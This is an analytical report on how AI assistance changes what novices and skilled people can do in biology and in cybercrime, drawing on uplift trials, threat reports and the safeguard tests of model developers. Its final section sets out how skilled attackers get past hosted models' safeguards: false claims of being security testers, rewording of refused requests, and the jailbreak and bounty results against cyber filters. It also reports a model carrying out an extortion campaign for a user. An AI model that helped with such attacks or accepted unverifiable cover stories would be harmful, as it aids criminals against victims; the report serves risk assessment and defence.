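If attacks are rare because few people want to use such weapons, making more people capable adds little risk, but if they are rare because the people who want to use them seldom have the skill, AI could add a great deal. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II* takes the second view, though it warns against taking the numbers too literally. It assigns most of the risk of catastrophe to non-state attackers, because many people and groups would be motivated if the technology were widely available. The restraint of experts cannot settle which explanation is right, because it is evidence about the intentions of people who already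 have the skill, and AI would mostly matter for people who do not yet have it.

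## What biology trials show at each level of skill

Researchers running uplift trials in biology have mostly recruited novices and people with PhDs, and have tested them far more often at a desk than in a laboratory.

### Novices in the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest laboratory trial so far, in which Active Site found no statistically significant benefit from AI for novices. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience had 39 four-hour sessions to complete five tasks that together imitated making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. Of these, 77 people chosen at random could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet. Neither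 group received training in laboratory techniques, and the people who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. Both rates were below the median forecasts in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, which were 27% with AI and 12% without it. Virologists were furthest off, at 40% and 30%.

The results on individual tasks look somewhat better for AI. The AI group had the higher success rate in four of the five tasks. In growing cells, 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. It was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

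Hong and colleagues then pooled all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI lowering the chance of success by about a quarter, having no effect, or more than doubling it. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they had planned. The planned comparison was also weak, because they had designed the trial for success rates of about 19% and 40%. At the rates they saw, it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The trial makes a very large benefit unlikely but does not rule out a smaller one.

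Researchers from SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and RAND reviewed the trial's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026). They disagreed with the many readers who had taken the result as proof that a lack of hands-on skill had held novices back. One core task began with a design choice that participants could make entirely at a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen correctly, but many of them had asked for several sets of materials, including the right one. The researchers looked at what people used in their last attempt and found that only 29 had a design that could have worked. Twelve people completed the task, which is 21% of the original 56 but 41% of the 29.

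Bad advice therefore explains part of the failure that observers had blamed on poor manual skill. The 41% may slightly overstate the novices' ability, because those who picked a workable design were perhaps also the more able ones. Rodriguez and colleagues add that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and answer badly written questions much better. If so, the trial is already a poor guide to what a novice could do with a current model.

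### Novices at a computer

The study in which novices with AI outperformed experts on some tasks was entirely computer-based. Zhang and colleagues, from Scale AI, SecureBio and two universities, gave 57 novices eight sets of biology problems. Ten of them, from fields such as English and philosophy, answered written questions over two months, alternating between having AI and having only the internet. The other 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, did longer computing tasks, usually one each, with or without AI.

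Novices were right about 5% of the time without AI and just over 17% of the time with it, roughly three and a half times as often. The headline claim that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87) is based on a ratio of odds, meaning right answers divided by wrong ones. Novices with AI also beat experts without it on three of the four sets with expert scores, though the experts had at most half an hour for each question.

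This study found much more uplift than the laboratory trial, even though both relied on models from around mid-2025. Part of the explanation is that a person at a computer can hand in the model's answer. On one set of molecular biology questions, the best model working alone scored 49%, while novices using AI scored 25%, so copying the model's answers would have raised many novices' scores. In a laboratory, a person has to carry out the answer and then work out what went wrong when the cells are dying. Participants in both of Active Site's groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

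The laboratory trial also set a harder test, because completing its core sequence required success at three tasks, while a novice at a computer can get one question right and the next one wrong. The two headline figures are on different scales, too. Active Site's success rates for growing cells, 69% against 55%, have a ratio of 1.25, but the ratio of the odds is about 1.8.

AI's measured benefit also depends on what the comparison group has to work with. For one of their eight problem sets, Zhang and colleagues gave every novice the key scientific paper. On that set, novices with AI scored 53% and novices without it scored 58%. The researchers suspect that novices who had the paper only needed to read it, not search for the information. Some of AI's advantage elsewhere may therefore have come from finding the right source, which a determined person could eventually do without AI.

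Earlier trials of novices were very small. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes an Anthropic trial in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Zhang and colleagues describe the uplift in Anthropic's trials as notable and say it contributed to the stricter protections for Claude Opus 4. The Future of Life Institute listed no such trial for the other six companies it compared.

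### People with some training

The main trials of people between novice and PhD level date from 2024 and tested models that developers have long since replaced. All of them measured planning or written answers, and none involved laboratory work.

OpenAI tested GPT-4 on 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. A student with only one such course is very close to a novice. Some participants had only the internet, and others also had GPT-4. On a ten-point scale, the model raised the accuracy of answers by 0.25 points for students and 0.88 for experts. It raised completeness by 0.41 for students and 0.82 for experts. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review by Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), calls the overall effect on accuracy mild at most and not statistically significant.

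RAND put 36 people with mixed backgrounds into teams of three and had them plan a biological attack. Teams with one AI model scored slightly lower than teams with only the internet, and teams with another scored slightly higher, but neither difference was statistically significant. The models' refusals hindered the teams, so the result is less informative about a model without safeguards. Because each team received a single score, the trial also can't show how much AI helped the members who knew some biology.

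Meta's trial of Llama 3 came closest to testing moderately skilled attackers as a named group. Meta formed pairs of low-skill participants, who had no formal training, and pairs of moderate-skill participants, who had some training and practical experience in science or operations. Each pair had six hours to plan a chemical or biological attack. Meta reported no significant uplift from the model but gave no figures for either skill level.

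More recent evidence about this group is indirect. Half of Active Site's participants came from biological subjects, and Hong and colleagues found no sign that earlier biology experience changed how much AI helped people grow cells. But the entry rules excluded anyone with more than two weeks of hands-on practice, so they were comparing novices with slightly more experienced novices. Chan and colleagues also mention junior researchers who successfully edited genes with the help of an AI system called CRISPR-GPT, but this was a demonstration without a controlled comparison.

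No published laboratory trial appears to have compared how technicians or experts perform with and without AI. The Economist's *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* (May 2026) reported that the field still lacked good data on whether AI helps people with biology experience more than novices. It quotes Cassidy Nelson, a researcher at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, who is especially worried about individuals with some expertise.

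### Biologists with PhDs

The best recent evidence on trained people comes from Anthropic's system cards, the test reports it publishes with its models. In 2026 the company ran several exercises with biologists who had PhDs but no background in weapons or defence. Participants generally used versions of the models without safeguards.

| Model and date | Participants and task | Comparison | Result |
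|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | 28 biologists, writing a laboratory plan for a difficult virus | 6 with the internet only, 10 with Claude Opus 4.6, 12 with Mythos Preview | The Mythos Preview group did significantly better than the internet group, but its best plan still had two fatal mistakes |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | 10 biologists, planning a catastrophic attack | None | No plan both owed much to the model and looked likely to succeed |
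| Claude Mythos 5, June | 5 teams of a biologist, an operations expert and a skilled AI user, planning a catastrophic attack | None | Teams reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, but every plan had critical gaps |
| Claude Mythos 5, June | 6 biologists, each with an AI expert, protecting a crop from an engineered disease | 3 specialist teams and 3 generalist teams, all with AI | Two generalist teams beat all three specialist teams |
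| Claude Mythos 5.1, September | 5 biologists, each with an AI expert, on the same crop problem | 2 specialist teams and 3 generalist teams, all with AI | Specialists scored slightly higher, but graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart |

Only the first of these trials measures uplift against people without AI. Some accounts say that trial had 33 participants, but five of those were runs in which the model worked alone. Anthropic had graders check the plans for 18 possible mistakes, any one of which would have ruined the procedure. Plans written with Mythos Preview contained 4.3 of them on average, and plans written with the older Opus 4.6 contained 6.6. An earlier group using Opus 4.5, an older model still, averaged 5.6, but it had an extra day, though not more working hours. With groups this small, differences in conditions or participants can easily hide a difference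 between models.

The people in these trials are experts only in a loose sense. Under Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's scheme, a biologist with a PhD and no experience of weapons is a sub-expert, so most participants belong at the upper end of the middle group. The teams of three in the June exercise fairly closely resemble a small funded group with one graduate scientist. Developers therefore test some moderately skilled people, at least on paper. These exercises don't include technicians, whose strength is practical work.

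Anthropic also ran a small trial in chemistry, in which seven chemists with PhDs used Mythos 5 and three had only the internet. The chemists with the model got significantly more done, although problems with scaling up still limited their plans.

### Whether training multiplies AI's help

Chan and colleagues suggest that people with basic university training may gain more from AI than novices, because they ask better questions and can judge the answers. The paper cites no trial that tested this. The opposing view is that novices gain most because they start with the least skill.

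Some evidence suggests that more skilled users get more help from models. In OpenAI's trial, the experts gained slightly more than the students on both measures. Anthropic found that chemists got more scientific help from Mythos 5 when they had more expertise and were better at getting answers from it. In the September tests, Anthropic observed that users who knew how to challenge the model's recommendations caught more of its errors, while others carried the errors forward. Staff with scientific backgrounds, who were helping with those tests for the first time, said they had to rely on their own subject knowledge to ask questions that produced anything useful.

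Joe Torres, who helped run the Active Site trial, saw what happens when people lack that knowledge. He told The Economist that the models would "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

The crop exercises favour the second view. If generalists and specialists do about equally well with AI, and specialists would have done better without it, the generalists must have gained more. Nobody tested the teams without AI, so the specialists' advantage without it is an assumption, but a reasonable one, since two of the specialists in June were world-leading experts on the disease. Even in September, specialists kept a modest edge because they noticed technical details that the model had missed.

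Several experts who tested Mythos Preview independently remarked that it helps most where the user knows least. One of them cautioned that people may just be worse at recognising errors outside their own field. This is a serious problem for any study that asks participants how much a model helped them, because a novice who missed five mistakes may report a more helpful session than an expert who found all five.

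In the virus-planning trial, the model working alone averaged 4.0 fatal mistakes, slightly fewer than the 4.3 of biologists using the same model. On that task, a PhD added nothing measurable to what the model could do by itself. This is weak evidence, because there were only five solo runs and the model had extra tools in them. But it is consistent with the results of the novices who scored below the models they were using. When a model is better than its user at a written task, the user's training may hardly matter.

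Which of the two views is right probably depends on how often the model is wrong. Suppose a model's plan contains four fatal mistakes, and a trained person spots each one 70% of the time while a novice spots each one 30% of the time. The trained person finds all four in 24% of cases and the novice in 0.8%, so training makes success 30 times as likely. If a better model makes only one such mistake, the trained person succeeds 70% of the time and the novice 30%, so training only slightly more than doubles the chance of success. As models make fewer errors, novices should therefore catch up in relative terms, although the absolute gap in this example grows from 23 percentage points to 40.

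Rodriguez and colleagues found that newer models avoid mistakes that earlier models made, which suggests that some of this catching up is under way. Mythos Preview's fatal mistakes suggest that it had not yet fully caught up in April 2026.

### Size of the gain and level reached

Even if we knew who gains most from AI, we would not know who becomes dangerous. On a test of virology troubleshooting, Zhang and colleagues found that AI raised novices' scores from 5% to 28%, above the 22% that experts scored without it. Despite this large gain, the novices still got most of the questions wrong, and the researchers did not measure how experts would have scored with AI.

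The PhD biologists who used Mythos Preview also improved, but none produced a complete plan. Their plans averaged 4.3 fatal mistakes, well above the threshold Anthropic had set for a notable result, which was fewer than 1.8. Even a flawless plan would still have to be carried out in the laboratory, which Anthropic says is difficult for experts too.

In Active Site's trial, AI made no clear difference to whether novices completed the core tasks, yet nine novices completed them, five without any AI. They had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials, and the tasks were easier than real work, so this is a long way from making a dangerous virus. But the trial does show that some beginners could already do work that many specialists consider hard to learn without a teacher, which measuring only the gain from AI would miss.

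For moderately skilled people, the level reached matters more, because a small gain may be all they need to succeed. Chan and colleagues similarly argue that even a modest improvement can matter more for states and groups with comparable resources, which can combine it with specialist staff and good equipment. A ratio alone, such as 1.42 or 4.16, doesn't show what level people reached, so a trial would also need to report how many people in each group met a standard that matters for harm.

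This also limits how well the trials can test the late-warning argument, that help for novices appears only after models have long been helping more skilled people. Testing it would require comparing people with and without AI at several skill levels, using the same task and models throughout. OpenAI's 2024 study made this comparison at two levels, but it used written questions and a model that barely helped anyone.

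### Why the laboratory trial of skilled people is missing

Skilled organisers for such trials are harder to find than money. Four people worked on the Active Site trial for more than a year. METR puts the trial's cost at $1.9 million, about the same as developing a leading set of biology test questions, and most of that cost would not grow with the number of models tested.

Trials with skilled participants are harder to run. Teams of experts are harder to recruit than novices, and success is harder to define for new research than for an established procedure. Work on realistic dangers also needs closer oversight. Making parts of a biological weapon to show that AI helps would probably violate the Biological Weapons Convention, as The Economist's article notes, so researchers have to use harmless substitutes.

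Technicians vary more in experience than novices do. One may have grown cells every day for ten years and never assembled DNA, while another does that routinely but has never grown cells. In a small trial of technicians, chance could put most of the people who already know a task into one group, and that imbalance could hide any effect of AI.

The usual remedy is to compare people with themselves, by having each person do some tasks with AI and others without it. Zhang and colleagues did this with their ten participants from outside the sciences. The method suits written questions, because answering one teaches people little about the next. It suits laboratory work less well, because a technician who has spent three weeks learning a procedure with AI cannot forget it before trying again without it. Researchers would need pairs of different but equally hard tasks, and would have to vary the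 order.

Testing whether AI helps trained people more than novices would be harder still, because it means comparing two gains. Detecting a difference between two gains takes about four times as many people as detecting a difference of the same size between two groups. Active Site's planners thought 150 people would be enough to detect a rise from 19% to 40%. They would have needed around 600 to detect an equally large gap between technicians' gains and novices' gains.

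Active Site has planned a follow-up trial for late 2026, but Torres told The Economist that his team was especially interested in "AI power users", people who are adept at getting the most out of models. Skill with AI is different from skill in biology, so researchers may learn more from that trial about software engineers than about technicians. Frequent model releases will also complicate the trial. Four new frontier models came out during the eight weeks of the first trial, and another four, which were better at biology, came out before its results appeared.

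## What AI adds to skilled cybercriminals

The evidence on cybercrime differs from the evidence on biology because criminals already use AI to break into companies, and developers and security firms catch some of them.

### Who does what in a criminal operation

*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) describes how computer crime became an industry. In the 1980s a small number of skilled hackers built their own tools. Later hackers sold tools to people who had trouble using them, then found they earned more by renting out the tools with help included. Under this arrangement, known as cybercrime-as-a-service, a criminal can buy most of an attack from specialists.

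Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays. An attack of this kind may involve several specialists, and AI affects their work unevenly.

| Role | Work | What AI changes |
|---|---|---|
| Access broker | Steals logins and sells them | Speeds up the search for victims and the writing of convincing messages |
| Malware author | Writes malicious programs, often to rent out | Replaces much of the programming |
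| Operator | Works inside the victim's network and takes data | Can replace some of the work, though few criminals use it this way |
| Negotiator | Sets the price and puts pressure on the victim | Reads stolen accounts, suggests an amount and drafts the demand |
| Money handler | Turns the payment into money the group can spend | Little reported change |

Programming is a smaller part of cybercrime than outsiders tend to assume. Hughes and colleagues argue that organisation, administration and salesmanship matter more than programming to most criminal businesses, and that getting the money out is a common obstacle. Suppose programming and break-ins take up 40% of a gang's working time, and AI makes that work ten times faster. The other 60% takes as long as before, so the same people can handle only about 1.6 times as many attacks.

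AI has also created a new kind of specialist, who resells access to models. The May edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), a regular report by the company's threat intelligence group, describes professional services that open accounts automatically and give criminals anonymous access to premium models. Hughes and colleagues cite research from 2023 on 212 services that sold jailbroken models, all of which relied on eight underlying systems. Criminals can therefore buy access to a jailbroken model without knowing how to get past its safeguards themselves.

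### SaferAI's nine risk models

In December 2025 Murray and colleagues, several of them at the research organisation SaferAI, estimated how much AI adds to the yearly damage from nine kinds of attack. Each of their models multiplies four numbers:

*expected damage per year = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per successful attack*

The attacker has to complete every necessary stage, so the chance of success is itself the product of the chances of completing each one. Small improvements therefore compound. If AI raised each of the four numbers by 20%, expected damage would roughly double.

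| Attacker | Attack | Target | Estimated effect of 2025 AI on total damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Deceptive emails that lead to fraudulent payments | Organisations with money or valuable data | Largest increase |
| OC2 | Data theft and extortion with purchased logins | The same | Increase |
| OC2 | Theft of logins by an access broker | The same | Increase |
| OC3 | Flooding a service with traffic | The same | Increase |
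| OC3 | Ransomware | Small companies | Increase |
| OC3 | Ransomware | Large companies | Decrease |
| OC4 | Sabotage | Small infrastructure sites | Increase |
| OC4 | Sabotage | Large infrastructure sites | Increase |
| OC5 | Espionage | Governments and other targets of interest to states | Decrease |

The researchers first used records of past attacks and expert reviews to estimate the damage if AI gave attackers no useful help. They then asked how the four numbers would change if every attacker had unrestricted use of a model that could solve certain problems from Cybench, a set of 40 hacking-contest exercises, and BountyBench, a set of 40 real software flaws. The lower of two ability levels represented the best AI of 2025, and the higher one represented a model that could reliably solve all the problems.

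Nine cybersecurity experts made these estimates for ransomware against small companies. They worked separately, discussed their answers in a workshop and then estimated again. A single scenario could require 50 estimates from each person, so for the other eight scenarios the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five specialists with different backgrounds. One human expert checked the results for implausible numbers.

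AI helped OC1 attackers committing email fraud the most, mainly because models could already write personalised messages and collect information about the recipients. Otherwise, an attacker's level did not clearly predict how much AI helped. In the OC2 data theft scenario, AI increased the number of attacks but not their chance of success. AI also increased the number of ransomware crews attacking small companies, but had little effect on the number attacking large ones.

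The two decreases are weak evidence that AI made the strongest attackers less dangerous. The simulated experts reasoned that AI tools might mislead or hinder capable attackers, but they also gave narrower ranges than the original estimates, which cut off some of the high values that had raised the average. The researchers think both effects contributed to the decreases.

In the ransomware scenario for small companies, human experts expected a much larger increase in damage than simulated experts did, in some comparisons more than ten times as large. The two groups nearly agreed on the chances of success but disagreed about quantities with no natural upper limit, such as the number of attackers, for which the simulated experts gave figures up to 70% lower. If three such figures are each 70% lower, their product is less than 3% as large.

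The human estimates have their own problems. A few very high ones pulled up the average, which lay above at least three quarters of the estimated range of outcomes. One expert gave a figure only a third of the baseline, apparently because they had overlooked it. Another gave the same answer for every level of model capability.

This disagreement also affects the comparison between skill levels, because email fraud ranked first only in the simulated estimates. If human experts had estimated all nine scenarios, ransomware crews might have ranked higher. The models give little reason to assume that novices gain the most from AI in cybercrime, but they do not show that attackers at all skill levels gain equally.

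The AI systems behind the lower ability level are now old. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved 55% of the Cybench problems, and the best system on BountyBench, from OpenAI, had solved 12.5%. In June 2026 Meserole told the House subcommittee that Anthropic's Mythos was the first model to complete every task in Cybench. On one of the two benchmarks, AI has therefore reached the level that Murray and colleagues treated as a future possibility. Their estimates of damage at that level were again much higher. But defenders also have AI, and the models behind these estimates do not include any improvement in defences.

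### What criminals have done with AI

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a newcomer, an experienced developer and an extortionist whose skill is harder to judge.

The newcomer, based in the United Kingdom, advertised ransomware with professional features on criminal forums, at three price levels from $400 to $1,200. This person seemed unable to write or repair the difficult parts without Claude. Anthropic reports no sales or victims, so the case is evidence that a newcomer can make ransomware with AI, but not that it did much harm.

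A Russian-speaking developer understood the inner workings of Windows but left much of the programming to Claude. Some of the programs appeared on a public malware-scanning site within two hours of Claude writing them. AI may have saved this developer time more than it made up for a lack of training.

The extortionist used Claude Code against at least 17 organisations in about a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers and emergency services. Claude looked for ways in, collected data, studied the victims' finances and wrote demands of $75,000 to $500,000. One model did parts of the broker's, author's, operator's and negotiator's jobs. Anthropic concluded that one person could now have the impact of a whole criminal team.

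Anthropic does not rate the extortionist's skill, but the extortionist gave Claude written instructions with preferred methods and priorities for choosing victims, which suggests some experience. Anthropic also does not report whether any victim paid. Breaking into 17 organisations is a considerable achievement for one person, but to make money a ransomware crew has to do more than break in.

In May 2026, Google reported a clearer case involving established criminals. It said several prominent criminals had been planning a mass attack using a previously unknown flaw in a popular tool for managing computer systems. Google was highly confident that AI had helped them find the flaw and write the program to exploit it, though it did not think they had used its own model, Gemini. The program contained textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score, both typical of a language model.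 Google alerted the tool's maker and may have prevented the attack.

Hughes and colleagues had argued that criminals rarely discover new kinds of flaw, because they lack the money and skills for research and because older methods are still profitable. Google's case suggests that AI could change this. The evidence is indirect, though, because a program's style is better evidence that AI wrote it than that AI found the flaw. Google also caught the criminals while they were still planning, so nobody knows how well the attack would have worked.

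Later reports focus on speed. According to CyberInsider, Google's September 2026 edition describes a financially motivated attacker who used a team of AI agents to build and launch a large password-stealing operation in less than six hours. *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (Townsend, 2026) draws a broader conclusion in its title. The six-hour operation is good evidence that AI can do an access broker's work quickly, but it provides little evidence about whether the attacker could have broken into a target that normally only a state can breach.

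By November 2026, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) was reporting that attackers increasingly used groups of autonomous agents instead of simple prompts. John Hultquist, Google's chief analyst, had already said in ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* that AI had helped the operations of all these attackers. If he is right, merely using AI no longer distinguishes a skilled criminal from a newcomer.

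### A year of banned accounts

The broadest set of cases comes from Guru and colleagues, who analyzed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They recorded 13,873 actions, about 17 per account, and matched each one to a technique in a standard catalogue of attack techniques.

Two thirds of these people, 560, used Claude to help develop malicious software, which is the malware author's work. Only 54, or 6.5%, used it for the operator's work of moving between systems inside a victim's network. Those 54 had an average risk score of 56 out of 100, compared with 47 for all the accounts.

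The share of accounts with at least a medium risk score rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain some of the increase, but they also saw more people with low or moderate skill using Claude during live attacks, not just to prepare for them.

Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a shorter account of the same data, reports that the least skilled people used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. Anthropic takes the small difference as a sign that AI now does technical work that less skilled attackers could not do themselves.

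That is plausible, but the numbers cover only what people used Claude for. An expert who can carry out most of an attack unaided might ask for help only with the tedious parts, while a newcomer asks for help with everything. The two could therefore have similar counts despite very different abilities. The skill ratings are also uncertain. Claude assigned them based on each person's prompts and tools, so it might have rated a newcomer who copied an expert's instructions as an expert.

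### Newcomers and established criminals

Hughes and colleagues looked for the same change in criminals' own conversations and found much less of it. They collected 97,895 discussions that touched on AI from criminal forums, from November 2022 to December 2025, and closely analysed about 3,200 of them. People who could already program got most of the benefit from AI coding tools, which they used to look things up, check for errors and write ordinary code. Newcomers found little use for the tools because the forums already offered ready-made programs.

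The finding fits Anthropic's cases better than it first appears to, because cybercriminals have long been able to buy what they lack the skill to make. AI therefore adds little for a newcomer who can buy ransomware for a few hundred dollars, but it saves many hours of work for a malware author who sells ransomware for a living.

Hughes and colleagues found that newcomers to the forums valued the company of other hackers and a sense of belonging as much as the skills they learned. The researchers also found much interest in "dark AI", jailbroken models advertised for crime, but very little discussion of whether such models had proved useful. AI had made the most difference in work that criminals had already automated, such as running fake social media accounts, manipulating search results and some kinds of romance fraud.

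For established criminals, the main effect of AI may be that more victims become worth attacking. Meserole told the subcommittee that skilled attackers might once have ignored small water companies, hospitals and local governments because the return did not justify the effort. For example, if an attack on a small company has a 10% chance of bringing in $30,000, it returns $3,000 on average. A crew whose time costs $5,000 per attack would lose money. If AI reduces that cost to $1,000, the same crew makes an average profit of $2,000 without becoming more skilled.

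Other criminals can also decide that AI is worth using. Hughes and colleagues point out that competition for victims, infrastructure and customers eventually limits the growth of any criminal business. If many access brokers can steal logins in an afternoon, for example, the price of a stolen login should fall. That would reduce criminals' profits, but not necessarily the harm to victims.

None of these sources is based on a representative sample of criminals. Anthropic studied only people it had caught. Hughes and colleagues studied people who post on forums, and left out serious organised crime. Much of Google's information comes from investigating break-ins that somebody noticed. Security companies also have a commercial reason to present criminals' experiments as major threats, as Hughes and colleagues point out.

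The bias can be large. If 1,000 newcomers and 200 professionals misuse a model, and the developer catches half of the newcomers but only 5% of the professionals, it will find 500 newcomers and 10 professionals. Professionals would make up 2% of the known cases but 17% of the people misusing the model. A developer who designed safeguards around those cases would unintentionally be planning for newcomers.

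The same bias makes it hard to tell whether professionals have changed how they work since 2025. The forum discussions that Hughes and colleagues analysed most closely end in December 2025, before most of the cases in which teams of agents ran attacks. Their conclusion that AI had caused little disruption may now be out of date, even if it was right at the time.

### Money in place of skill

Criminals could buy expertise from other criminals long before they could get it from a model, but few people sell entirely new discoveries. A result from July 2026 suggests that using a model can produce some of those too.

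*Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack on HAWK, a proposed American standard for digital signatures meant to remain secure against quantum computers. HAWK had survived two years of expert review. The attack effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. Finding it took 60 hours and about $100,000 of model use.

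That sum is ten times the budget RAND assigns to an OC2 operation and a tenth of the budget it assigns to an OC3 operation. A ransomware crew could fund five such projects with a single $500,000 payment. On price alone, a moderately skilled group could do research that once required a team of specialists.

The result does not carry over directly to crime, however. A researcher had to work with the model, and the figures do not show how much that person's judgement contributed. A group with $100,000 but no cryptographer might spend it on 60 hours of work that looks convincing but is wrong. A criminal would also have to get past filters and account checks to use a similarly capable model this way.

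The discovery would also have been hard to turn into money. Nobody was using HAWK, so it protected nothing a thief could take. Even with a flaw in widely used software, criminals must break into victims' systems undetected before the victims patch it, then collect and launder the payment. Researchers can test a cryptographic attack repeatedly in private, but a failed attempt on a live network may alert its owner.

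Most criminals also have cheaper options. For $100,000, a gang could buy more than 80 copies of the British newcomer's most expensive package. As long as old methods work on badly defended victims, few gangs have a reason to pay for original research.

Spending money on AI models can therefore replace some criminal skills much more easily than others. It works best for finding software flaws, because attackers can often install a copy of the program on their own computers and test it privately. The previously unknown flaw that Google discovered in May could be an early example. The spending helps the operator less, because the operator gets fewer chances, and it helps the person who launders the ransom even less.

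### OpenAI's warning about Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out a "Critical" level of cyber ability in Astra. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at the lower "High" level. A model reaches the Critical level if, for example, it can invent and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal.

Such a model could do most of the technical work in a criminal operation. Its user would still need access to the model, money to run it and a way to profit from the attack, but would hardly need to know how to hack. An established crew already has ways to choose victims and collect payments, so the model would supply the technical skill, which is the hardest part to recruit.

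OpenAI's tests were preliminary, and the company did not say that Astra had reached the Critical level. It began monitoring Astra for risky actions whenever the model was used as an agent, including during training and testing, and planned further tests with government agencies and safety organisations.

The Critical level concerns well-defended targets, but criminals can make money from badly defended ones. A model that could not break into a major bank might still let a ransomware crew attack ten times as many small companies. OpenAI's High level therefore matters more for most cybercrime, and the company had already rated models High before Astra.

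## How each safeguard on a hosted model holds up against a skilled attacker

Even if a hosted model can do most of a criminal's technical work, the criminal must first get past the developer's safeguards. Each layer tests something different. A technician with a respectable employer may pass a check that stops a ransomware crew, but may be stopped by a filter that the crew has the time and money to wear down. Much of the published detail comes from Anthropic's tests of its own products, but outsiders produced some of the results, including the least favorable ones.

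### Refusals

Refusals depend on the model itself recognising a dangerous request. In Anthropic's tests, reported in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, about 97% of Mythos 5's answers to single harmful requests gave no help with the harm. The requests covered 16 subjects in seven languages. Mythos 5 is the same model as Fable 5, which is open to everyone and has extra filters, but it has fewer restrictions and is only for vetted customers.

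The other 3% matters most to people who keep trying. If every rewording had an independent 3% chance of success, an attacker would have roughly even odds of succeeding at least once in 23 attempts. A model that refuses one version will probably refuse similar ones, though, and many of the 16 subjects are less serious than weapons. But the test used only single requests, so it doesn't measure how often someone who learns from each refusal would succeed.

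Anthropic also ran longer conversations in which a simulated user pursued a harmful aim. In one, the user asked for each part of a propaganda campaign as a separate technical question. Mythos 5 declined the later requests because of what the earlier answers added up to. This makes it harder to hide a plan by splitting it into parts, though the model can only weigh requests it sees together.

A believable cover story is a more serious problem. The operators of GTG-1002 got past Claude's refusals in 2025 by posing as security testers, and the weakness remains. Anthropic's *System Card* for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) reports that Mythos 5.1 accepts claims of authorisation it cannot verify somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5 does. A technician or professional hacker can describe a plausible project from experience, while a novice may not know what one looks like, so refusals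 are the safeguard that skill alone is most likely to defeat.

### Filters on requests and answers

An attacker who gets the model to comply still has to get past separate filters. Fable 5's cyberattack filter has two stages. A small program called a probe monitors the model's internal activity during every exchange and passes anything suspicious to a second AI model, which helps decide whether to block it. When an exchange is blocked in Anthropic's own apps, a weaker model answers instead, which at launch was Claude Opus 4.8.

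Anthropic's published list of what the cyber filter should block includes plainly criminal work, such as writing ransomware or sabotaging a water system. It also includes much of what security professionals do every day, such as testing a network by breaking into it or writing programs that exploit flaws. Anthropic plans to block the second kind "until we have better controls to limit access to known good actors". Few novices do such work, so the block mostly affects trained people. The filter doesn't cover fraud that involves no malicious software, although email fraud was the crime for which Murray and colleagues estimated the largest increase in damage from AI.

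To test the filter, Anthropic wrote a set of realistic attack tasks that somewhat older models could usually complete, so a failure meant that the safeguards had worked, not that the model lacked the ability. Anthropic distinguishes a narrow jailbreak, which works on one task, from a universal one, which works on most or all of them. It also ran bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding weaknesses. Participants in the public bounty attacked a version of Opus 4.8 protected by filters much like Fable 5's, and the three outside companies in the table mostly did the same.

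| Tester | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | A few hours, then about two more days | Answers to single questions within hours, and later some steps of longer attacks, but no reliable way to complete them |
| Public bounty | About 100,000 attempts, or roughly 1,000 hours | Two narrow jailbreaks, both on simpler tasks |
| Private bounty | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreaks |
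| Trajectory Labs | Five days adapting an earlier method, and about five on another technique | One method that exploited a browser flaw, several narrow jailbreaks on simpler tasks, and no universal one |
| 10a Labs | About 20 hours | No success in producing ransomware |
| ALICE | Not published | Inconsistent blocking of borderline requests, but no completed task |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Up to 400 exchanges per run | 5% of short tasks completed |

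The automated attacker completed 57% of the tasks on Opus 4.8 with its usual filters and 73% on the older Opus 4.7, so Fable 5's filters were a large improvement.

RAND's attacker levels help show who could put in this much effort. By the earlier estimate, a lone hacker (OC2) has about 160 working hours and a crime syndicate (OC3) has nearly 7,000. The whole public bounty took about six times as long as the lone hacker has, but only a seventh of the syndicate's time. Yet the UK institute made partial progress in less than three days, well within the lone hacker's hours, so skill in attacking AI models seems to matter more than time.

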